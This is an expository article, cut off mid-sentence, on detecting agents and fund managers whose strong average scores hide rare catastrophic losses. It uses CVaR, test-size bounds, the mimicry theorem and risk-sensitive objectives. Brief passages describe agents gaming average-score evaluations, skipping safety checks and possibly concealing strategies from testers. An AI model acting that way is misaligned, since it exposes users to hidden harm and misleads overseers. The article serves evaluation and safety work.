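# Detecting hidden tail-risk strategies in agents that score well on average

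## What a hidden tail-risk strategy is and how tails are measured

A tail-risk strategy gives good results in most runs and very large losses in a few. The name refers to the tails of a distribution of outcomes, the thin ends that contain the rare extremes. Such a strategy is hidden when people can't tell it from a safe one using the evidence they have, typically an average score or a limited set of test runs.

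The problem first appeared in finance. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) describes investment managers whose pay rises with good returns but falls much less with bad ones. These managers have an incentive to take risks that "generate severe adverse consequences with small probability" and pay generously the rest of the time, because such risks seldom show up in periodic reports to investors.

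AI agents can learn the same kind of strategy through training, without anyone choosing it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, usually with the goal of earning the highest average reward. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car on a highway. Driving faster earns more reward because the car arrives sooner, but on rare occasions the road is slippery and the car crashes. Speeding looks like better driving over a few hundred trips if the road is dry on all of them.

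### Agents, returns and costs

Agents include both robot controllers and language models. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) defines an agent as any machine-learning model that takes an input and randomly generates an output and a trace, which records what happened along the way. For a robot, the input is a starting state and the trace is its path. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the trace is the intermediate text, including reasoning and tool use such as web search.

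The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it observes. One complete run of a task is an episode. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, attach two totals to an episode τ of T steps:

$$R(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T, \qquad C(\tau) = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T.$$

R is the return, the sum of the rewards. C is the episodic cost, the sum of a separate measure of harm or rule-breaking. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, sum costs the same way for language-model agents, scoring the risk of each step in a workflow. Cost should be kept separate from success because an agent can leak a password while finding a correct answer. For this reason, Shabadi and Alur compute the loss from the trace and measure the accuracy of the final output separately.

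Starting conditions, the environment and often the policy itself vary by chance, so a policy has a distribution of returns and costs. The average reduces that distribution to one number, which can hide a costly tail. Pan and colleagues show that if a small fraction ε of runs costs C_tail and the others cost almost nothing, the mean cost is about ε × C_tail, which can be small even when C_tail is enormous.

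### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures borrowed from finance describe the tail directly. Both depend on a tail level α, the fraction of worst outcomes under examination, so that α = 0.1 means the worst 10%. Value at risk (VaR) is the threshold that marks off this fraction. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the outcomes inside it. For a return Z, low values are the bad ones, and *Return Capping* (2025) gives the definitions as

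$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_x(Z)\,dx.$$

For a cost C the bad values are the high ones, so the same two quantities sit at the upper end of the distribution:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \inf\{q : P(C \le q) \ge 1-\alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

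Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes does not exceed. A safe agent has a high CVaR of return and a low CVaR of cost.

Estimating CVaR from test runs takes only sorting and averaging. Tetteh and Fleming run each policy for 100 episodes and average the ten most costly. In their example, the budget is 25 per episode, and a policy incurs zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, four times the budget.

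Conventions vary between fields. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, specify the tail by confidence level, so their levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 correspond to α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, call CVaR "expected shortfall" and reverse the sign, so that a loss is positive.

### Agent A and Agent B

Suppose two agents do the same job. Agent A earns a return of 1.0 in every episode. Agent B earns 1.2, except that in one episode out of 10,000, at random, it loses 1,000.

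B has the higher mean, at 0.9999 × 1.2 − 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 1.10. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is its average over the worst tenth of all episodes. That tenth consists of the catastrophic episodes, with probability 0.0001, and ordinary episodes, with probability 0.0999. B's CVaR is therefore (−0.0001 × 1,000 + 0.0999 × 1.2) / 0.1 ≈ 0.20, which is much worse than A's.

A catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per episode is hard to measure by testing. The chance that 1,000 independent test episodes contain no catastrophe is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90%. Nearly all the remaining sets of 1,000 episodes contain exactly one.

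| | Agent A | Agent B, true value | Agent B, 1,000 tests, no loss | Agent B, 1,000 tests, one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1.2 | −8.8 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 1.0 | −8.8 | 1.2 | −98.9 |

An estimate of B's CVaR from 1,000 episodes is never close to the true value of 0.20. Usually it is 1.2, and B appears better than A on every row. About one time in ten it is −8.8 or lower, and B appears far worse than it is. A fully informed designer would choose a different agent by CVaR than by the mean, but using CVaR doesn't reveal a rare loss that the record doesn't contain.

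VaR does badly here even with perfect information because, as Acerbi and Tasche point out, it marks only where the worst cases begin, not how bad they get. B's VaR at α = 0.1 is 1.2 whether the rare loss is 1,000 or a billion. Acerbi and Tasche also object that VaR can rate a combination as riskier than the sum of its parts, as two independent copies of B show. At α = 0.00015, one copy has a VaR of 1.2 because its loss is rarer than the tail level, so an assessor who checked each copy separately would find nothing. Two copies together suffer at least one loss with probability 0.0002, which is above the tail level, and their joint VaR drops to about −999.

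Many papers describe CVaR as the expected return given that the return is at or below VaR, a shortcut that also fails on this example. It is correct for continuous distributions, but every episode of B returns at most the VaR of 1.2, so the shortcut gives the plain mean of 1.10. Acerbi and Tasche's definition removes the excess probability at the threshold and gives the correct value of 0.20, as does the integral above.

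### Three origins

An agent can end up with B's strategy instead of A's for three reasons. Each calls for a different remedy, and a remedy for the wrong cause may have no effect.

In the simplest case, B is the better choice by the designer's own standard because its mean return is higher. A learner that maximises expected return and estimates everything correctly will choose B, and this need not be a mistake. Over a million independent episodes, B would earn about 1.1 million against A's 1.0 million, and the chance variation in B's total would be only about 10,000. An operator who can absorb each loss should prefer B. But if one loss ends the business or kills someone, the designer cares about something the mean leaves out.

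The remedy is to change the objective to CVaR, which several algorithms can optimize. According to *ACReL* (2021), this produces policies that trade expected performance for avoiding catastrophic episodes. Choosing the tail level α is then a value judgement. In the example, A has the better CVaR for every α up to about one half, and above that, B does. A milder real case appears in *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026), where language models wrote rules for admitting batches of work to graphics processors. Rules selected for their average performance did worse than first-come-first-served in 7.5% of cases. Selecting on the CVaR of the difference from that baseline improved the tail, and the average still beat the baseline.

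A different failure occurs when the rare loss never comes up in training, so the agent's estimate of the mean is itself wrong. If B's loss instead happens once in 2,000 episodes, B's true mean is about 0.70, clearly below A's. But an agent that has tried the strategy 1,000 times has a 61% chance of never having seen the loss, in which case it will value the strategy at 1.2. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) describes the same difficulty with failing network links, sudden gusts that roll a robot over, and market turmoil. At their natural frequency, these events may happen too rarely for the agent to estimate the value of its situation correctly.

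A CVaR objective does not help much here, because if the data don't include the loss, the tail computed from them won't either. NS and colleagues warn that risk-averse algorithms are very prone to ignoring risk when data are scarce. The agent needs experience of the rare event, or a sound way to extrapolate to it. Frank and colleagues use importance sampling, which makes the event more frequent in a simulator and then reweights the results to correct for the change. Suppose the simulator produced the original B's catastrophe in one episode out of ten instead of one in 10,000. Each catastrophe would be given a weight of one thousandth and each ordinary episode a weight slightly above one. The estimated mean would again be 1.10, but it would be based on many more catastrophes. The method assumes that somebody knows the event's true frequency and thought to put the event in the simulator. Those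 are strong assumptions for the disasters people most want to find.

The last possibility is that the reward omits the loss. If the speeding car earns reward for arriving early and a crash only ends the episode, training may have included many crashes without giving the car much reason to slow down. Its incentives resemble those of Rajan's managers, whose pay reflects the upside of a bet more than its downside. More training does not help, and neither does computing CVaR on the reward. If B's catastrophic episode receives a reward of 1.2, every statistic computed from the reward counts it as 1.2, however large the harm. Someone has to measure the harm and include it in the reward or in a separate cost.

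Repairing the reward may not be enough. Recording B's loss as a cost of 1,000 gives a mean cost of only 0.1 per episode, which a limit on mean cost could easily permit. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) adds that the constrained training methods of its time suited costs that the agent observes often, and were not designed for violations that come from rare events. An agent trained on the repaired reward may therefore still never have seen the loss.

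Once someone has found a catastrophic episode, the training logs help to tell these causes apart. If the episode's recorded reward was normal, the reward function failed to penalise the catastrophe. If the reward was very low but no such episode occurred in training, the agent's estimate was wrong. If training included such episodes at about the right rate and the agent still kept the strategy, the objective probably favoured it.

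### Strategy, variance and error

B's returns have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 10. An agent that earned either 11.1 or −8.9 on a coin toss would have almost exactly the same mean and standard deviation, but its risk would not be hidden, because ten episodes would almost certainly show both outcomes. In nine out of ten records of 1,000 episodes, B's measured standard deviation is zero, so a tail-risk strategy can look steadier than the safe alternative.

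A strategy's losses also tend to depend on identifiable conditions. *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) gives the example of a portfolio whose VaR for the coming week is $10 million. It may be more useful to know that the VaR is $100 million if the stock market falls by 5% or more and $1 million otherwise. The speeding car's crash risk is likewise concentrated on slippery roads. The argument that an operator can absorb B's losses one at a time assumed that episodes are independent, but a thousand cars with the same policy may all meet ice on the same morning.

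An isolated error has no such pattern behind it. For example, a sensor glitch might make the car brake for no reason. The glitch brings no benefit in ordinary episodes and would not normally recur if the same road and weather were restored. The car's speeding, by contrast, earns reward on every dry trip and becomes dangerous whenever the ice returns. Fixing the glitch does not reduce performance, but replacing B's strategy with A's reduces it by 0.2 in almost every episode, so further training for a high average will tend to restore B's strategy. Some failures fall between the two. A language model may comply with one odd kind of harmful request every time without gaining anything elsewhere. Test scores alone are not enough to determine which kind of failure caused a single bad episode.

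Tail risk depends on an event's effect as well as its rarity, since many infrequent events change almost nothing. Frank and colleagues therefore restrict their definition of rare events to those with a large effect on the value of the agent's policy.

A tail-risk strategy can stay hidden without intent or concealment. Rajan's managers had a motive to hide their risks from investors, and an agent that could tell tests from real use might conceal its strategy too. B doesn't need to, because most test records would not contain the loss even if its rule were published in full. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give an example on the scale of a commercial chat model. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes the model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion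 prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

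## Theory and simulation: what a record of returns can prove

A test record without a single failure puts an upper limit on how often the agent fails. If each episode ends in catastrophe with probability p, independently of the others, then n episodes in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

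If an agent's true failure probability were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of its n-episode records would contain no failures. Agent B usually earns 1.2 but loses 1,000 in one episode out of 10,000. A record of 1,000 episodes without a failure gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on its failure probability, which is thirty times the true rate. An agent that failed in 0.3% of episodes would lose about 1.8 per episode on average, and about one in twenty such agents would produce the same clean record.

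A tester needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing B's loss at least once. Showing that B has a higher mean than Agent A, which always earns 1.0, takes about half as many. B's mean is higher if it fails less than once in about 5,000 episodes, and 15,000 episodes without a loss would establish that with 95% confidence. But at B's true failure rate, 15,000 episodes include at least one loss 78% of the time, so B would usually not pass this test even though its mean is higher.

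The comparison with A also assumes that the tester knows the size of the loss. A clean record puts an upper bound on how often a catastrophe happens but contains no information about how bad it would be. If the loss might be a million instead of 1,000, 15,000 clean episodes are compatible with an average loss of 200 per episode.

Measuring a failure rate takes much more data than seeing one failure. Lo considers an event that happens with probability p each year. An estimate from T years of data has a standard error, or typical error, of

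$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}.$$

For an event with a true annual probability of 5%, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 475 years of data, and the error is still a fifth of the probability. Estimating B's failure rate with the same relative precision would take about 250,000 episodes, which would include roughly 25 catastrophes.

Analysts often avoid this requirement by assuming that returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. They can then estimate the mean and variance from ordinary results and use them to calculate the tail. Lo objects that the added precision comes entirely from the assumption, and that hedge-fund returns have many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

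All these sample sizes assume that episodes are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the agent will be used. Thirty thousand car trips in summer include no icy roads, and 30,000 trips spread over several winters may include only a few dozen icy mornings. Testers who can ice a road deliberately need far fewer trips.

### Picking the best scorer

Developers usually train several agents and keep the one with the best score, which makes the winner's record less informative than it looks. Lo illustrates the problem with the Sharpe ratio, the most common measure of investment performance relative to risk:

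$$S = \frac{E[R] - R_f}{\sigma}.$$

Here R is the fund's return, R_f is the interest rate on a safe asset such as government bonds, and σ is the standard deviation of the fund's returns.

Suppose a group of funds have no skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, and their measured ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of five funds will have a measured ratio of 1.16, and the best of 30 will have 2.04. For comparison, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a ratio of 0.98 from 1992 to 1999. The best fund's measured ratio also varies less as the group grows, which makes it look more dependable. With 30 funds, its standard deviation is about 0.5.

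Longer records reduce this kind of luck. If each measured ratio came from eight years of data instead of one, chance errors would shrink by a factor of √8, and the best of Lo's 30 funds would average about 0.7. But an agent can avoid a rare loss by luck over a much longer record. Suppose 30 agents each earn 1.2 in ordinary episodes and lose 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 on average, so that their true mean is about 0.2. A test of 1,000 episodes would reveal a loss in any given agent 63% of the time. On average, about 11 of the 30 would show no loss, and the chance that all 30 would show one is about one in a million. A developer who picks the top scorer will therefore almost always get an agent with a measured mean of 1.2, six times its true value.

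*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) corrects for selection among candidates with the Bonferroni rule, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For a winner with a clean record chosen from m agents, the rule changes the upper bound from 3/n to ln(20m)/n. With 30 agents the bound is about 6.4/n, so the test has to be roughly twice as long. Alternatively, the developer could discard the scores used for selection and test the winner on fresh episodes, where the 3/n bound applies.

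The correction can make an apparently conclusive investment record inconclusive. Foster and colleagues examined Berkshire Hathaway, a company famous for its long run of high returns. They calculated a p-value of 0.00095, meaning that the chance of a record this good without real outperformance was at most about one in a thousand. But they had picked Berkshire because it was a star performer. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected p-value is 0.475, which is too high to count as evidence of real outperformance.

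### The mimicry theorem

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that a fund manager with no skill can deliberately reproduce the results of any skilled manager for a long time, without knowing how the skilled manager gets them.

They compare a fund with a benchmark, such as government bonds or a share index. If the benchmark grows by a factor y_t in year t, the fund grows by x_t y_t, so x_t = 1.04 means that the fund finished the year 4% ahead. A manager is unskilled if the expected value of x_t is never above 1, whatever happened in earlier years. The theorem concerns any target series x₁, …, x_T in which every value is at least 1. An unskilled manager has a strategy that achieves the whole series with probability at least

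$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{x_t}.$$

The proof constructs the strategy one year at a time. Suppose a fund holds $100 and the manager wants a 4% gain for the year. The manager sells contracts that will pay their buyers $104 in total if some unlikely event happens, such as a sharp fall in share prices on a particular day. If the event has a probability of 1 in 26, the fair price of the contracts is $4, and the fund now holds $104. In 25 cases out of 26, the event does not happen and the fund reports a gain of 4%. In the remaining case, the fund owes everything it has. The fund's expected value is still $100, so the manager has added no value.

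For a target x_t, the manager picks an event with probability 1 − 1/x_t and so survives the year with probability 1/x_t. Multiplying these survival probabilities over the years gives the theorem. In Foster and Young's version, the contracts are share-index options that can expire within a day, and the manager holds the benchmark for the rest of the year.

A manager who aims for 4% a year survives for ten years with probability (25/26)¹⁰, or about 68%. In Foster and Young's example, the target is 10% a year and the probability of surviving ten years is 38.6%. They work out the fees on a $100 million fund under a typical hedge-fund contract, which pays the manager 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the gains above a benchmark. If the safe interest rate is 5%, a skilled manager who really beats it by 10% a year earns somewhat more than $80 million over the decade, while the mimic can expect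 somewhat more than $40 million.

A good record should therefore impress an investor less when mimics are more common. If one manager in ten can truly deliver 4% a year and the other nine are mimics, then ten successful years raise the probability that a given manager is skilled from 10% to only 14%. The theorem does not establish how common mimics are, but Foster and Young expect many of them because hedge funds are cheap to start and potentially very lucrative.

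The result rests on two main assumptions. First, managers can sell bets on rare events at a fair price or better, which makes the record possible. Second, fees are never negative, so a manager whose fund collapses loses future income but doesn't have to pay anything back. This makes the record profitable for the manager. The result holds whether the manager is a con artist or sincerely believes, after a run of luck, that the bets are good. Foster and Young point out that investors end up in essentially the same position either way.

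### Longer records and penalties

No unskilled manager can have a higher chance of success than the theorem gives. An unskilled fund's expected growth factor relative to the benchmark is at most 1, and its value can't fall below zero. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it outgrows the benchmark by a factor of C or more is therefore at most 1/C.

Foster and colleagues turn this limit into a test of skill. They accept a fund's outperformance at the 5% level only if its value has grown twentyfold after correcting for the safe interest rate and market-wide movements. At 4% a year, that growth would take 76 years.

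The Piggyback Fund is an invented example used to compare the Markov test with the t-test, a standard method that compares a fund's average outperformance with how much that outperformance varies. The fund holds the S&P 500 and uses a mimic's bet to raise its return by 2% every six months. The t-test gives it a p-value below 0.00001, even lower than Berkshire Hathaway's 0.00005. The Markov test in its basic form gives 0.14 for Piggyback and 0.013 for Berkshire.

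The regular 2% jumps in Piggyback's returns would look suspicious on a chart. But a manager can disguise the scheme by taking smaller bets every month and adding random variation. Foster and colleagues describe a version that appears to earn an extra 4% a year and lasts for about 25 years before going bankrupt. The t-test would find the extra return highly significant, but the Markov p-value after 25 years would be about 0.37.

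A test this cautious will also reject some skilled managers, but the loss of power can be moderate. If returns follow the distribution that finance theory usually assumes, a version of the Markov test that adjusts the size of the investment misses less than 30% of the cases that the t-test would detect at the 1% level. *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns* (2012) reports a similarly small loss of power, at high levels of significance, for a related test that corrects for tail losses yet to happen.

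Changing how managers are paid does not solve the problem either. Many funds pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous highest value, but a mimic's fund rises every year until it collapses. Postponing the bonus for ten years doesn't deter a patient mimic, because the bonus grows just enough to offset the growing chance of a collapse. Requiring managers to invest in their own fund doesn't change the ratio of the mimic's expected earnings to the skilled manager's.

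Foster and Young consider penalties the best remedy in theory, but find that penalties fail too. Suppose managers must deposit an amount δ, which they lose if the fund collapses. Let g be the fund's total growth relative to the benchmark, and φ the fee for achieving it. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and earned δ(g − 1), so the job is worth taking only if

$$\varphi > \delta(g - 1).$$

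A mimic succeeds with probability 1/g and otherwise loses the deposit. The job is worth taking for the mimic if

$$\frac{\varphi}{g} - \delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right) > 0,$$

which rearranges to exactly the same condition. For example, with a deposit of $10 million and a target of 4% a year for ten years, both managers want the job if the fee is above $4.8 million. Any penalty large enough to keep out mimics who don't mind risk will also keep out the skilled managers.

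### From fund managers to trained agents

Trained agents rarely sell financial options, but they can still make small, regular gains by risking a rare, large loss. The speeding car does this, and so does an agent that skips a safety check that almost always passes. Selecting agents by average score will favour this behaviour if the losses don't appear in the record.

The analogy is weaker here because financial markets offer a huge range of bets at roughly fair prices, while a task may offer none. An agent that plays chess, for example, has no equivalent of an icy road. The mimicry theorem therefore does not guarantee that every high score can be faked, and evaluators have to check whether a particular task lets an agent trade safety for reward.

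In one respect an agent's position is worse than a fund's. A fund can lose only what it has, which is why 4% a year must come with a substantial chance of collapse. The harm from an agent has no such limit. Suppose a strategy earns an extra g per episode and risks a loss of L. The bet is fair when the probability of the loss is about g/L, and the chance of n clean episodes is then about

$$e^{-ng/L}.$$

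With g = 0.2, a record of 1,000 episodes is clean 82% of the time when L = 1,000 and 99.98% of the time when L = 1,000,000. A larger potential catastrophe therefore makes a clean record more likely. Markov's inequality doesn't help here because it requires a limit on the possible losses. A designer who wants to use a test like that of Foster and colleagues must first establish the largest possible loss in one episode.

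Penalties are more promising for agents than for managers. The argument against them assumes that skilled managers could invest their deposits better elsewhere, but an agent in training has no outside investment to give up. Reinforcement learning can also assign a large negative reward to a catastrophe, so the assumption that fees are never negative no longer holds, although this helps only if training includes the catastrophe. But a developer who only discards the agents that fail and deploys the best survivor is in much the same position as an investor choosing among funds that have not collapsed yet.

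The theorem also assumes an observer who sees only results. Foster and Young (2010) conclude in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their past returns alone, and that reforms need to come with transparency about positions and strategies. Unlike an investor, who can't rerun last year with a market crash added, people who evaluate an agent can often rerun it under conditions they choose, and may be able to examine its policy directly.

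### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo tested a strategy of this kind on real market prices by simulating a hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. The fund started with $10 million and sold put options on the S&P 500 every month from January 1992 to December 1999. A put option pays its buyer if the index falls below a set level, so selling puts amounts to selling insurance against a crash. The fund set that level about 7% below the current index and sold options that expired within three months. The number it sold depended on how much collateral the exchange required.

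| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Best month | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 | $27.21 | $3.67 |

(Lo lists the last row as total returns of 2,721.3% and 367.1%, but the monthly figures compound to those numbers as final values.)

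Picking the luckiest of many funds can't explain a Sharpe ratio of 1.94 over eight years, since the best of 30 unskilled funds would reach only about 0.7. The fund earned its returns by selling insurance against market falls during a period without a severe crash. In its first trade, on 20 December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 contracts for about $1.1 million. They would pay out if the index was below 360 when they expired in March. Each contract covered 100 times the index, so every point below 360 would cost the fund $230,000. A fall of about 19% in the index by March would have wiped out the fund's $10 million.

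The fund's losses in August and September 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt, were a warning. It lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, together about twice as much as the S&P 500 lost, and an attentive investor might have asked why. But it gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%, against 24.5% for the index. Surviving the crisis could easily have made the fund look more robust.

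A list of the fund's trades would have given the strategy away immediately. Lo therefore invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which takes the same kind of risk without holding any options. It owns shares in 500 companies and discloses every position. Lo shows the weekly positions for one of them:

| Week | Share price | Shares held |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40.00 | 7,057 |
| 3 | $36.50 | 33,013 |
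| 11 | $41.25 | 2,441 |

The fund's trades follow a formula that reproduces the effect of having sold a two-year put option on ten million shares at $25, though they look like a respectable strategy of buying when the shares are cheap and selling when they recover. As the price falls, the fund borrows to buy more and more shares, so its losses accelerate in a collapse. The price never came near $25 in the half-year that Lo shows.

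Even a complete list of the fund's holdings could mislead an investor, because the danger lies in what the fund would do at prices it had not yet encountered. A full log of an agent's actions has the same limitation, since each action may look sensible in the circumstances that came up while the policy would act disastrously in others. Regressing returns on market movements can sometimes reveal a fund's hidden exposure, if the data include large enough movements.

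### How to maximise a Sharpe ratio

Capital Decimation Partners did well on the Sharpe ratio for a systematic reason. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which strategy gives the highest possible ratio to a manager with no special knowledge. Let i stand for one possible state of the market at the end of the year, such as a crash or a boom. Let p_i be its true probability, and let q_i be the probability implied by the price of a contract that pays $1 in that state. The strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio earns the following return above the safe interest rate:

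$$x_i^* = \bar{x} + \frac{\bar{x}}{S_*^2}\left(1 - \frac{q_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where x̄ is the strategy's average excess return and S_* is the maximum Sharpe ratio.

Investors pay extra for protection against crashes, so in a crash q_i is much larger than p_i and the strategy loses heavily. In a boom the ratio q_i/p_i approaches zero, and the return levels off at a fixed maximum. The best strategy by this measure therefore has limited gains and a long tail of losses. A manager can approximate it by selling options that pay their buyers after extreme movements in either direction.

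Selling off the largest gains raises the Sharpe ratio because an unusually good year increases the standard deviation, which the ratio uses as its measure of risk. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical analyst who always knows which half of the companies in each industry will do better. The analyst never has a losing year, but the combined Sharpe ratio is only 4.26 because some years are much better than others. By contrast, *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes a manager who sells one option and puts all the money in a safe asset. If the option expires without a payout, the fund has a positive excess return with no variation, so its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite.

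Over the long run, the advantage is much smaller. In one of Goetzmann and colleagues' examples, a share index has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.63. Selling a single type of option raises it to 0.73, and the theoretical maximum is 0.75. These figures include crashes at their proper frequency. A short record may include none, and Goetzmann and colleagues note that the measured result depends crucially on whether an extreme event happened during the sample.

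In 1998 Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted of having the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. The ratio seems to have been high partly because the fund sold put options on American share indices. The fund had told investors that it could lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. One of those investors, the Art Institute of Chicago, lost nearly $43 million.

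### A manipulation-proof measure

Goetzmann and colleagues went on to design a measure that managers can't improve with such tricks, which they published in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007). For a record of T periods, each lasting Δt years, the score is

$$\hat{\Theta} = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right).$$

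Here r_t is the fund's return in period t, r_{f,t} is the risk-free interest rate, and ρ is how much the investor dislikes risk, typically between 2 and 4. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) describes the score as a certainty equivalent, the steady return above the interest rate that such an investor would value as highly as the fund's actual results.

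Rácz explains why the measure takes this form. The score rises with every return, so genuine opportunities for profit count in the manager's favour. It rises more slowly as returns get larger, so a manager can't improve it just by borrowing money to take bigger risks. Because each period contributes separately, a manager who has been lucky early on can't protect the record by moving everything into safe assets, a trick that works on the Sharpe ratio. The power function keeps the measure consistent with standard theories of market prices, so that managers without special information score best by holding the benchmark.

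With ρ = 3, the formula averages the inverse squares of the fund's growth factors. A month in which the fund loses half its value counts as 4 in that average, and a month in which it loses 90% counts as 100, compared with about 1 for an ordinary month. Severe losses can therefore dominate the score, but only if they are in the record.

The mimic who aims for 4% a year shows what happens otherwise. If the benchmark is the safe asset, each year the fund survives contributes the same amount, so a surviving fund scores ln 1.04, or about 3.9% a year, for any value of ρ. A collapse reduces the fund to zero and the score to minus infinity, so the mimic's average score over all possible histories is also minus infinity. In that sense the measure can't be fooled. But 68% of mimics survive all ten years and score 3.9%, exactly the same as a manager who earned 4% a year through skill.

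Lo's first fund would also score very well. With ρ = 3, its monthly returns give a score of about 37% a year before subtracting the interest rate, compared with about 15% for the S&P 500. The data include the fund's 1998 losses, which lower its score, but not nearly enough to change the ranking.

The measure may also change only slightly when moderate tail risk does appear in the returns. Maillard calculated its penalty for skewness, which is how lopsided a distribution is. For a fund with a monthly standard deviation of 6%, close to that of Capital Decimation Partners, the basic penalty for risk at ρ = 3 is 0.54% a month. An extra unit of skewness towards losses increases this penalty by only about 3%. The effect is much stronger for more volatile funds and for higher values of ρ.

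Rácz also describes a way to use the measure as a warning sign. The doubt ratio, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2010, estimates how strongly an investor would have to dislike risk to choose the fund's pattern of returns. It is roughly

$$\frac{2\bar{x}}{s^2} + 1,$$

where x̄ is the average excess return and s² is its variance. Very high values suggest that returns are suspiciously smooth. Brown and colleagues found 34 hedge funds out of 1,710 with a ratio above 150, and other statistical tests also raised suspicions about 80% of the 34. The ratio would catch a mimic who reported exactly the same gain every month. Capital Decimation Partners has a doubt ratio of only about 20, because its monthly returns varied too much to look smooth.

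## Theory: training objectives that penalise the worst outcomes

Developers can try to prevent an agent from learning a tail-risk strategy by training it on an objective other than average return. The new objective determines how heavily a rare loss counts. It also complicates training, because most reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on a property of averages that most risk measures lack.

### Exponential utility and variance

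One of the earliest risk-sensitive objectives is exponential utility, which Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, trace to work by Howard and Matheson in 1972. Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, write it for a return Z as

$$U_\kappa(Z) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\kappa Z}\right].$$

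The result is the certain return that the designer would accept in place of the gamble Z. The parameter κ sets the aversion to risk. When κ is close to zero, the objective is nearly the mean, and as κ grows it approaches the worst possible return. For small κ it is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] - \frac{\kappa}{2}\mathrm{Var}(Z),$$

which is the mean-variance objective. Some algorithms optimise this simpler expression directly.

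The mean-variance approximation is inaccurate for rare catastrophes. Agent B, which earns 1.2 in most episodes and loses 1,000 in one out of 10,000, has a variance of about 100. With κ = 0.01, its mean-variance score is 0.60, but its exponential utility is −116. If B instead lost 10,000 in one episode out of a million, its variance would stay the same and its mean-variance score would rise to 0.69, but its exponential utility would drop to about −8,600. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, also note that mean-variance objectives underestimate rare catastrophes.

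However, exponential utility is hard to tune. With κ = 0.001, B scores 1.03 and beats Agent A, which always earns 1.0, but with κ = 0.01, B scores −116. Exponential utility may also need far more data than CVaR. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) compares upper bounds on the samples needed to learn a good policy when the agent applies a risk measure at every step. The bound for exponential utility grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the bound for CVaR grows only as a power of it. The CVaR bound is also proportional to 1/α², so going from the worst 10% of outcomes to the worst 1% multiplies it by 100.

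### CVaR as an ordinary average

CVaR looks awkward to optimise because the set of worst episodes changes whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way around this by introducing a target y:

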